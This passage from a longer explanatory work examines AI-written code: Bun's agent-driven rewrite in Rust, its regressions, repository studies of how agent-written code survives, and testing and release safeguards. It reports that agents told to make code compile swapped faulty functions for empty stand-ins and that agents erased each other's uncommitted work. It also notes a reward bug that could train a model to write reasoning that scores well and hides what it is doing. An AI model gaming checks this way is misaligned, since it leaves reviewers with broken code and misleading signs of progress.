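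Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he ran agents on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, and two others reviewed it. In the reviews Sumner describes, the reviewer saw only the changed code and was told to assume it was wrong. More rounds of the same process dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors and then with failing tests. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Sumner merged the change on 14 May, after 11 days. It added just over a million lines, and he estimated that the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

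He himself monitored the agents' output, read samples of the old and new code side by side, confirmed that the tests were really running, and decided to merge. By then the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. On Linux it had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons.

Early on, agents that shared one copy of the project interfered with one another by running commands that set aside or erased uncommitted work. Sumner prohibited those commands and divided the agents among four copies. The interference delayed the work but left no fault in the finished program. Agents did affect the code when, asked to make it compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reported that the behaviour stopped within hours.

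By 8 July users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team had corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one of them is:

```text
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

The function in the brackets adds a file to a list of pages that need refreshing. In Zig it always runs, but in Rust the release build that users install leaves out `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. Page refreshing therefore worked in the developers' build but broke for some users. The bug is easy to miss in review because the Rust line looks like a faithful translation of the Zig.

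Another regression came from a temporary value left in the code. An agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64, where the original used 2,048, and a comment next to the number marked it as a placeholder. This lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The AI reviews, Sumner's own checks and the full test suite had all missed the error.

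More regressions appeared after the public release of 1.4.0, the first version written in Rust. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), the release notes of 4 September, lists fixes for 202 issues and labels at least 15 of them regressions in 1.4.0. One caused network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less to time out early. Another could cut off the end of a streamed response. The notes do not separate faults in the translation from faults in other work on the same version, so adding the 15 to Sumner's 19 would be a mistake.

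A fair assessment also has to count the faults that the new version removed. Sumner listed 128 bugs from the last Zig version that 1.4.0 fixes, though not all the fixes depended on Rust. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Prisma, which sells database and hosting services, had encountered memory leaks and a connection fault in the old version. It tested the Rust version for these problems and then chose that version for the public beta of its hosting product.

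The rewrite was an unusually favourable task for agents. The old program defined the correct behaviour in almost every case, and the test suite did not depend on the programming language. Most requests for new features have neither advantage. If regressions got through even with both, a team with fewer tests and no working original should expect more of them for the same amount of code.

Bun is also built into other software, including Claude Code, so a regression in Bun could affect people who had never chosen to install it. Claude Code had included the Rust version since 17 June, weeks before that version's public release. The developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this on his own computer, where he found the label "Bun v1.4.0" inside Claude Code while the latest public release was still 1.3.14. Sumner wrote that barely anyone had noticed the switch, which is good evidence against frequent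 crashes but weak evidence against rare or silent failures.

### Errors in AI research code

Most software has users who may eventually complain about a wrong result. The output of a research program is often a number that nobody knew beforehand, so a wrong value can look like a discovery. Suppose an agent writes this program to score a model on 1,000 questions:

```python
scores = []
for question in questions:
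    try:
        scores.append(grade(model.answer(question)))
    except TimeoutError:
        continue
print(sum(scores) / len(scores))
```

`grade` returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model takes too long, the program leaves the question out of the total. An older model answers all 1,000 questions in time and gets 700 right, or 70%. A newer model spends longer on hard questions, so it runs out of time on 160 and gets 640 of the other 840 right. The program finishes without crashing and prints 76%, although the newer model answered only 64% of all the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the newer model is better.

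Researchers are also more likely to look for an error when a result disappoints them. Suppose that, of 100 errors, 50 raise the new method's score and 50 lower it. If researchers correct 80% of the errors that lower the score but only 20% of those that raise it, 10 that lower it and 40 that raise it remain. The remaining errors favour the new method, even though the original 100 did not.

A fault in a training program can do more lasting damage because it changes the model itself. Fixing the code does not fix a model that has already learned from the wrong reward, so the company may have to retrain it. Anthropic disclosed such an error when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward could read the model's written reasoning, which the company had meant to keep out of the scoring. This can teach a model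 to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Anthropic described the cause as a technical error and did not attribute it to AI-written code.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 5 found every flaw in other people's data and analysis code. A harder test would give an agent a research question, let it write the evaluation program, and have someone else calculate the same result with separate code. If the two results differed, the researchers would know there was an error without needing to know the right answer in advance. Matching results would still be wrong if both programs skipped the questions that timed out.

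## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

He and colleagues could not tell from one company's pull requests whether the merged changes needed more repair later. Public repositories are better for answering that question because Git, the system that records a project's history, keeps every version of every file. Researchers can take a line that an agent wrote a year ago and check whether it is still there, who changed it, and what reason they gave. Several groups have done this, and their results conflict.

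### From a commit to a hazard ratio

In studies of this kind, researchers determine who wrote each change, follow its lines through later versions, work out why somebody changed them, and then compare agents with people.

For the first step, Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared the author name, email address and signature of every commit with a list of known agents. Such traces usually identify agents correctly, but they don't show how much the agent wrote. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe an audit of 325 merged pull requests labeled as an agent's work. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, sometimes together with a person, and 6.2% were a person's work.

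The second step is hard because a line's number changes whenever somebody inserts lines above it. Xia and Miller replayed every later commit in order, updating each line's position, and then checked the results with `git blame`, a command that reports which commit last changed each line. For each line that someone edited or deleted, they recorded the date and the commit responsible. They counted a line as surviving if nobody had edited or deleted it by the end of the study.

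Simple methods of tracking merged code can report changes that never happened. Rahman and colleagues checked about 300 lines by hand. When a method looked for each line at its original line number, only 36% of the changes it reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that followed lines through moves and renamed files.

In the third step, researchers classify the later commit by its purpose. Xia and Miller used a program that scored the types of file changed and the wording of the first line of the commit message, such as the prefix "fix:", and passed unclear cases to a language model. They counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrective maintenance. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand, and agreement with the program was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

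The last step needs more than a comparison of percentages, because a line merged last week has had little time to change. Survival analysis deals with this by counting each line only for as long as researchers could observe it. On any day after merge, the hazard is

h(t) = lines changed on day t / lines still unchanged at the start of day t

and the hazard ratio is the agents' hazard divided by the people's. Suppose that 30 days after merge, 10,000 agent-written lines and 50,000 human-written lines are still unchanged, and that 15 of the first group and 50 of the second change that day. The hazards are 0.15% and 0.10%, so the ratio is 1.5. A Cox model, the usual statistical tool, estimates one average ratio over the whole period.

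If those two hazards stayed constant for two years, about 67% of the agents' lines and 52% of the people's would have changed. The agents' share is less than 1.5 times the people's, even though the hazard ratio is 1.5, because the agents' code runs out of unchanged lines faster.

### Tracing a repair back to its cause

Another method, SZZ, works backwards from a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. It is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It finds a commit that fixes a bug, lists the lines that the fix removed or altered, and uses `git blame` to find the commits that had last changed those lines. It then discards any commits made after the bug was reported and labels the rest as bug-inducing.

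SZZ assumes that a fix changes the faulty lines. The help-desk function shows how this can fail, because the simplest repair only adds lines:

```diff
 def recent(messages, n):
+    if n == 0:
+        return []
     return messages[-n:]
```

The fix removes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace and cannot identify the change that introduced the bug. In the invoice example, an engineer might repair the payment reminders by rewriting the comparison in `is_overdue`. SZZ would then wrongly attribute the bug to whoever wrote that comparison, which worked until the agent changed `format_date` in another file.

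Following lines forward has the same two weaknesses. The line `messages[-n:]` would be counted as surviving after the repair, and the fix for the reminder bug would be counted as a fix to human-written code.

Rahman and colleagues collected measurements of other errors in this kind of work. Switching the algorithm that Git uses to compare two versions changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. About 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flags come from refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated changes, and SZZ traces those lines as if they had been faulty. The starting list of bugs can also be wrong. In one study of five projects, people had misclassified a third of the bug reports.

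### More bug fixes at a similar rate of change

Xia and Miller tracked what happened to lines of code after they were merged in 182 projects, using commits merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They chose active projects in which agents had contributed for at least three months, and compared each agent-written line only with human-written lines in the same project.

| Reason for the later change | Hazard ratio, agents against people | 95% confidence interval |
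|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Corrective maintenance | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

The interval includes 1, the value for no difference, so the study found no clear difference in how soon agent-written and human-written code changed overall. However, agent-written code was corrected sooner. Within 180 days of merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The overall rates were similar partly because agent-written lines changed less often for other reasons, such as formatting and preparing releases.

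The hazard ratio adjusts for the younger average age of the agent-written lines and for the uneven spread of the two groups across projects that rewrite their code at different speeds. The raw counts adjust for neither and seem to show the opposite result, with 75.8% of agent-written lines surviving to the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines.

The gap in bug fixes opened almost immediately after merge and then stayed roughly constant, so many of the extra repairs fixed faults that somebody noticed within weeks. Faults that occur only under a rare combination of conditions, like the one in Microsoft's gateways, take longer to appear, and a 13-month study can follow only its earliest code for a full year.

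Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and people made the rest. Xia and Miller also found that a rise of 10 percentage points in agent-written code's share of a project was associated with 8% higher odds that a commit in the following month was corrective. If 20% of commits had been corrective before, that would mean about 21%. The odds rose by a similar amount when the researchers counted only commits by people, so the increase was not simply due to agents fixing agent-written code.

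To find faults that nobody had noticed, Xia and Miller ran two scanners on the files before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. For each line of source code changed, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For each line that lists outside libraries, they introduced 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, and no such scanner would detect that `recent` publishes a private conversation.

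The study also found weak evidence linking a lack of review to more maintenance. Across 177 projects, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agent-written code relative to human-written code. This is relevant to companies like the one He and colleagues studied, where humans reviewed a shrinking share of changes. However, the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and together the six project characteristics that the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Maintenance here includes changes of every kind, so the result does not show that unreviewed code needed more repairs. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, for example by rewriting their code more freely.

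Xia and Miller write that weak testing was also associated with more maintenance of agent-written code, though not significantly. But their estimate appears to show the opposite, with more maintenance in projects where test files made up a larger share of the changes. The interval around the estimate is too wide to support either conclusion.

### Reverts and security patterns by agent

Pooling all agents can hide differences between them. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined five agents separately, looking at what happened in the 90 days after merge. The data cover 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

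| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

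Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, in opposite directions. An average over all agents would mostly reflect Codex, because it wrote about three quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the table.

These figures are indirect. Kraishan searched for later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. As described, the search does not check that the commit undid that pull request. If many developers edit a file, the count will include reverts of other people's work. It will also miss cases where a developer rewrites bad code without using the word "revert".

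The revert rates are also hard to compare because many of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects that also used agents, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects. Users also choose which tasks to give to which agent. Codex may have a low rate because its code was better, because people gave it small and well-defined jobs, or because its projects seldom revert anything.

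Kraishan also searched the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code for text patterns associated with eight security weaknesses, such as a password written into the program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Rates for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's rate is probably due in part to the size of its pull requests, since longer changes have more places for a pattern to occur. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line, all the agents had rates close to people's.

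This seems to contradict Xia and Miller, who found more security warnings in agents' code. But the two studies used different detectors and units, and nearly 60% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's security analysis came from Codex. Xia and Miller's scanners recognise many more kinds of weakness than Kraishan's text patterns and also check outside libraries. Text patterns are also easy to get wrong. An early version of one of Kraishan's matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before it was corrected. Xia and Miller's result is therefore the stronger evidence on security, although neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit what it found.

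### Issues that stay in the code

Scanners can also show how long a problem remains in a project. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) applied them to 302,600 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 public projects. They scanned the changed files just before and after each commit, and attributed an issue to the AI tool only if it was new and lay on a line that the commit had changed. They then searched for those issues in the project's latest version.

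The scanners found 484,366 issues in 9.1% of the commits. Nearly nine in ten were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, mostly references to variables that do not exist, and 4.7% were security issues. The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches everything, like the one that turned a failed currency lookup into an exchange rate of 1.0.

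Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code added a handler that silently ignored any error in reading a file, and somebody corrected it within hours. In Firecrawl, which collects data from websites, Devin passed on an undefined variable, `cache`, which would crash that part of the program whenever it ran, yet the fault lasted 42 days. A request that Devin wrote in December 2024 had no time limit, so it could wait forever if the server never replied. The request was still there when the study ended.

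| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues left hardly depends on age, whereas the oldest group would have the fewest left if developers removed issues at a steady pace. One explanation is that developers fix what they notice in the first weeks and leave the rest. Another is that some of the code never reached the main version. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each project, including side branches where developers try out changes. An issue on an abandoned branch would be missing from the latest version even though nobody had fixed it.

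The 22.7% is also less precise than it appears. Two of the authors checked 99 of these classifications by hand and found 84 correct. The program had labelled 45 of the 99 as still present, about twice the share in the full data, so it is unclear how to apply the sample's errors to the full data. Two standard corrections give different estimates of the true share, about 16% and about 33%.

In the study, AI tools fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI tools introduce more issues than people do, or whether the issues they introduce last longer.

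### Why the same code gives different answers

Other studies add to the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Popescu and colleagues in which human-written lines lasted longer than any agent's. In another, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to need a repair within 30 days (odds ratio 1.62). But earlier work by Rahman and Shihab had found that agents' code lasted longer than people's. The studies used different projects and measured in different ways, so their results may conflict only because their methods differed.

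To separate the two, Rahman and colleagues kept the code fixed and varied the method. They tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects, all merged before August 2025, until the end of that year. They then ran 88 analyses with different combinations of defensible choices, such as how to track a line and whether to compare code within a project or across all of them. Half of the analyses covered Devin, which usually receives whole tasks, and half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people supervise to varying degrees.

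Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human-written code in 24 of 44 analyses, did not differ clearly in 19, and changed sooner in only one. Much of this difference comes from Copilot. Its lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human-written lines in the same projects, while the same comparison for the other three agents was compatible with no difference.

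For Devin, the answer depended on what the researchers counted. The ratios below compare its code with human-written code across all the projects.

| Each of these counts once | Hazard ratio, Devin against people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Pull request | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Block of consecutive lines | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |

One pull request accounts for most of the difference. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and hardly any of them changed later. Those lines are 42% of all the Devin lines in the study, so they make Devin's code look durable if every line counts equally, but the pull request has almost no influence if every pull request counts equally.

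The choice of statistical model matters even more than the choice of unit, because lines in one project often change together. In the Lingo.dev project, one style cleanup commit changed 128 of Devin's lines. A model that treats lines as independent counts that one developer's decision as 128 pieces of evidence. Under that model, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's. After an adjustment for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, about as many as chance would produce.

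Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between Devin's code and human-written code in any of the 22 analyses that compared code within the same projects. But only 31 projects contained both, too few to detect a difference smaller than roughly threefold, so the result does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human-written code.

This criticism applies less to Xia and Miller, who had already compared code within projects and allowed for lines that change together, than to Kraishan, who did neither. Rahman and colleagues re-ran Kraishan's measure of how often developers return to a changed file, and the differences between agents and people disappeared once they accounted for the project. They did not re-run the revert rates, but the gap between Codex and Devin could shrink for the same reason.

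Another weak point in Xia and Miller's main finding is the step that determines why a line changed. The message on the Lingo.dev commit was "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". A program that relies on keywords classifies the commit as a repair because the message contains "fix", which makes 128 of Devin's lines appear faulty. Two of the three language models that Rahman and colleagues tried classified it as an improvement to working code.

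Keyword rules agreed poorly with Rahman's hand labels for 618 commits, with a kappa of 0.38. The language models reached about 0.70, close to the 0.68 between two people. When the team repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, keyword-first labels gave a hazard ratio of 0.68 for corrective maintenance, which suggested that agent-written code needed fewer repairs. Labels from the language models gave 1.37, which suggested it needed more. Neither result was statistically significant.

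This does not refute Xia and Miller. Their classifier had agreed almost perfectly with a person on 100 commits, far better than the keyword rules that reversed the result, and the more accurate labels gave a ratio not far from their 1.49. They also studied newer code. However, one author checked a small sample, and an interval that begins at 1.05 leaves little room for labelling errors. It is plausible that agent-written code is repaired more often, but how much more is uncertain. Xia and Miller have published their data, so the obvious next test is to label their commits again with several language models and see whether the result holds.

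The two studies also differ on who later changes agent-written code. Xia and Miller attribute nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines to agents, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the commits that changed such code. Counting agents' co-author credits lowers that share only to 84%, so how agents are identified explains little of the gap. Much of the rest may be because Xia and Miller selected projects with sustained use of agents and followed them until May 2026, when agents were doing more of all kinds of work.

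Averages are also a poor guide to any particular team. In one project in Rahman and colleagues' data, 17% of the lines written by supervised agents had changed by the end of the study, compared with 93% of the lines written by people. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%.

### What repository histories leave out

In studies that track individual lines of code, a hidden defect counts as surviving code until somebody changes it. Code can also survive because nobody uses it or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

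The rate of repair depends on two quantities that the data cannot separate:

share of lines repaired = share of lines that are faulty × share of those faults found and fixed in time

Xia and Miller's rates of 4.0% for agents and 2.7% for people would arise if 5% of the lines in both groups were faulty and developers found 80% of the agents' faults but 54% of people's. The same rates would arise if 8% of agent-written lines and 3% of human-written lines were faulty, and developers found 50% of the agents' faults and 90% of people's. In the first case, agents are no worse than people, but their code gets closer attention after merge. In the second, agents write faulty lines at more than two and a half times the human rate. To distinguish between these cases, researchers would have to search equally hard for faults in both groups.

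The human group also contains some AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 pull requests labelled as human and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool that the label had missed. That estimate would not include pasted code, which leaves no trace. If such code needs repairs as often as labelled agent code does, it makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Under that assumption, if 30% of Xia and Miller's "human" lines came from AI tools, the rate for lines that people really wrote would be (2.7 − 0.3 × 4.0) / 0.7, or about 2.1%, and the ratio between the groups would rise from about 1.5 to nearly 1.9. If the share were 5.5%, the ratio would barely change.

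Researchers have to wait to see what happens to merged code, so their results are always about older tools. The agent code in Kraishan's study and in Rahman and colleagues' dates from before August 2025, and the newest in any of the four studies is from May 2026. Kraishan's study included only 459 pull requests by Claude Code. Newer agents may write fewer faulty lines, but they may also receive larger tasks and less supervision, so it is hard to predict whether their merged code will have more or fewer problems.

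Finally, all four studies used public projects. The results may not apply to a company's private code, which may have stricter tests, more valuable data or weaker review.

### Surveys and delivery data

Most of the published evidence on private code comes from companies that sell tools for catching software problems. Lightrun sells tools for debugging live systems, New Relic sells monitoring, and CodeRabbit sells automated code review. All three gain customers if engineering managers believe that AI-written code needs more checking, so their surveys and reports are best read as claims that still need to be tested.

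Managers' estimates of how much code AI writes can be far from a count. Xia and Miller cite a New Relic survey in which 67% of more than 200 technology decision-makers said that agents write over half of their organisation's code each week. In the public projects that Xia and Miller studied, which they chose for their use of agents, commits with an AI co-author made up about 7% of the total. Companies may use agents much more than these projects do, and commits and lines of code are different units, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

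CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) compared 320 public pull requests co-written with AI and 150 that appeared to be written by people alone, and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in the first group. CodeRabbit's own reviewing tool found the issues, so the result depends on how often that tool raises false alarms about each kind of code. The report also describes code at the time of review, when developers still have a chance to fix the problems before merging.

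DORA, a research programme at Google, gets closer to what users experience by asking software professionals every year how often their teams deploy, how often deployments fail, and how much unplanned work the failures cause. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in the amount delivered. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI delivered more, but their delivery was still less stable.

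These answers are also self-reported, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in ways that affect stability. However, Google sells AI coding tools, so an unfavourable finding is less likely than a favourable one to reflect its commercial interest. DORA's figures cover every change a team deploys, whether a person or an agent wrote it, so stability could fall because agents write worse code or because teams release more and larger changes than they can check.

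## Finding defects during and after release

A team that can't check every change thoroughly can still limit how many users a bad change reaches and how long it stays in service. The team can also search for defects with methods that don't require someone to think of the right test case.

### Canary releases, feature switches and rollback

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual procedure. Engineers install the new version on a small part of the service, the canary, and leave the old version on the rest, the control. A program sends perhaps 1% of the traffic to the canary and counts errors, crashes and slow responses for each version. If the canary does clearly worse, the program sends all traffic back to the old version (a rollback). Otherwise the new version receives 10% of the traffic, then half, then all of it.

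Errors should be counted separately for each version. If a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service rises by one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. Both versions should also run at the same time, because a difference between Sunday's errors and Monday's may only show that people use the service differently at weekends.

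A feature switch is a setting that turns one piece of code on or off while the program runs. The help-desk company could deploy the new message setting with its switch off, then turn it on for 100 customers. If something went wrong, an engineer could turn it off within seconds and leave the rest of the release in place. But ten independent switches can be set in 1,024 combinations, and a team will have tested few of them.

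Published evidence that canary releases help comes mostly from companies describing their own practice. The navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which promotes a canary tool that Google helped build. Dauginis and Chen reported in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They recommended canaries to guard against bad AI-written code, although they had not yet seen code quality fall.

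### How rare a defect a canary can reveal

A service with 10 million requests a day sends about 4,200 requests an hour to a 1% canary. If a defect causes a failure once in 100,000 requests, the chance that it appears at least once in that hour is

1 − 0.99999⁴²⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

| Canary | Requests | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for an hour | 4,200 | 4% |
| 10% for an hour | 42,000 | 34% |
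| 1% for a day | 100,000 | 63% |
| 10% for a day | 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

A larger canary exposes more people to an obvious fault. If a release fails 20% of its requests and is rolled back after five minutes, about 70 requests fail with a 1% canary, 700 with a 10% canary, and 7,000 with a release to everyone at once. A longer canary adds few failed requests, because the rollback still comes after five minutes, but it delays the release. Google advises running only one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day can run each canary for at most 72 minutes.

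A single failure also has to stand out from the errors that occur anyway. Suppose one request in 1,000 fails because of broken connections and similar trouble. A 1% canary then sees about 100 such errors a day, give or take 10, and nobody will notice one more. If b is the usual error rate and p the rate that the defect adds, the extra errors exceed three standard deviations of the random variation only when

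N > 9b / p²

where N is the number of requests. With b = 0.001 and p = 0.00001, N is 90 million, which a 1% canary would take 900 days to receive. One failure can be enough if it produces an error message that the service has never produced before and the monitoring software groups errors by type. Otherwise small canaries are useful mainly for large effects. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a fivefold rise in crashes as an example of what a 1% canary can detect.

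The calculation also depends on the canary receiving representative traffic. Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will probably miss them. The defect in Microsoft's gateway update got through a staged release this way.

### Silent failures and damaged data

A canary with the help-desk fault looks as healthy as the control, because a silent failure adds nothing to the error count. To catch it, a team has to check what the program produced as well as whether it ran. The help-desk company could run an hourly check that opens a sample of published pages and compares the number of messages on each with the customer's setting. This would flag a page set to 0 that shows 12 messages, even if nobody on the team had considered a setting of 0.

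Accountants use a similar check called reconciliation. They calculate the same total from two independent records and investigate any difference. Each night, the shop that sold jackets at an exchange rate of 1.0 could compare the dollar value of its orders with the money it received, converted to dollars at a bank's published rate. The 200 jackets would appear as $16,000 in orders and about $107 in payments.

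Totals can hide smaller errors. If one order in 1,000 is overcharged by 8%, the day's total is wrong by 0.008%, and a check that tolerates differences of 1% will miss it. Comparing orders one by one would find it. The check also needs its own source for the exchange rate. If it called the shop's `get_rate` function during the same outage, it would receive the same 1.0 and the totals would match.

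A rollback restores the old code but not the old data. When the help-desk migration replaced blank settings with zeros, the earlier version of the program would have read those zeros too. A canary may not contain such damage either, because it often shares a database with the control, so a canary on 1% of the servers can write wrong dates that the other 99% then read.

Teams can reduce this risk by keeping the old values until they have checked the new ones, and by logging every change to the data. A backup alone is a cruder remedy, because engineers who restore Monday's backup on Wednesday also erase two days of genuine changes by customers.

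### Rules that hold for every input

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for all permitted inputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. This test uses the Python tool Hypothesis on the help-desk function:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.text()), st.integers(0, 50))
def test_length(messages, n):
    assert len(recent(messages, n)) == min(n, len(messages))
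```

The test checks that the page shows `n` messages, or all of them if there are fewer than `n`. Even if Hypothesis picked `n` evenly from 0 to 50, 100 attempts would include a zero about 86% of the time. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails, which here is one message with `n` at 0. The test also rejects the mistaken repair `messages[len(messages) - n:]`, which can return too few messages when `n` is greater than the number of messages. That repair would pass a weaker test that only checked that the page never shows more than `n` messages.

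The programmer needs to know the rule that outputs must follow, though not the correct output for each input. Someone who mistakenly believes that 0 means "no limit" will write a rule that the faulty function satisfies.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed rules the code should follow, tested them with Hypothesis and wrote 984 bug reports. One package had a function that splits a dictionary into chunks, so joining the chunks should give the original. The agent's test showed that the function returned the first chunk repeatedly. Another test showed that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that allows only positive ones. The maintainers of both packages merged fixes.

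The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% of them valid (95% confidence interval: 42% to 70%). They estimated the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. That figure may be too low, because they drew the sample from the 80% of reports that an AI grader had scored highest and applied the result to all 984. The two reviewers agreed only modestly before they discussed the reports (a kappa of 0.31). In one case, the agent reported that a function for calculating Easter returned dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports a different calendar.

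### Comparing versions and planting faults

When a change should leave some behaviour alone, engineers can use the old version's output as the expected result. Before merging the new invoice dates, the engineer could have run the old and new programs on last year's invoices and listed every difference. The list would have shown the intended change to the printed dates and an unintended change to which customers were due a payment reminder. PatchDiff applied the same idea to benchmark patches. A team can also copy live requests to the new version and compare its replies with the real ones, without sending the new replies to users. Google cautions that copied traffic can disturb systems that store data, and a copied payment request could charge a customer twice.

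Comparing a new version's output with the old version's works poorly for new features, because the old version has no corresponding output. It also misses defects that both versions share, because their outputs match.

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy. If the tests still pass, they have missed that fault. Suppose the help-desk function already contained the correct repair, which returns an empty list when `n` is 0. If a tool deleted the repair, the tests for one, three and five messages would still pass, so the team would know to add a test for zero. The original faulty function, however, has no repair to delete. Mutation testing treats the existing program as correct, so it is weakest when the program leaves something out.

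*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined planted faults with version comparison to check proposed changes. A language model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants those faults in the old code and generates tests that pass on the old code but fail once the faults are planted. It then runs these tests on the real change. A failure there shows a difference in behaviour, which may be a bug or what the engineer intended.

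For the invoice change, such a test might check that an invoice due on 31 March is overdue on 3 April. It would pass on the old program and fail on the new one. Meta's researchers described the difference to engineers, instead of sending them the test code, and asked whether they expected it. Answering took at most a few minutes.

The study covered 22,126 generated tests from several methods. The method that inferred the purpose of a change flagged 7.9% of the changes for which it generated tests. Automatic filters discarded many false alarms and reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%. The researchers then contacted engineers about 41 differences, and the engineers confirmed that eight (19.5%) were bugs, though one passage of the paper gives seven. Four of the bugs would have caused serious failures.

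At five minutes each, the other 33 enquiries would have taken engineers less than three hours, which is little time to spend preventing four serious failures. That estimate excludes the computing cost and the researchers' work in examining 600 failing tests by hand. The system also ran only on changes that Meta had rated high-risk, and the study does not measure how many bugs it missed.

### Fuzzing and formal proof

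In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program many random or distorted inputs and watches for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. Suppose a program reads a file whose first byte gives the length of a name, then copies that many bytes. A fuzzer will soon try a file where the first byte is 200 but only three bytes follow, and the program may crash. The tester doesn't need to supply correct outputs, because a crash is wrong whatever the program was meant to do. Fuzzing alone would not find the help-desk fault, because `recent` returns a valid list without crashing.

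A formal proof covers every input instead of a sample. A programmer writes a specification in mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code meets the specification. An attempt to prove the length rule for `recent` would fail at `n = 0`. But a function that returned the oldest `n` messages would satisfy the length rule, so a useful specification must also require the newest messages in their original order.

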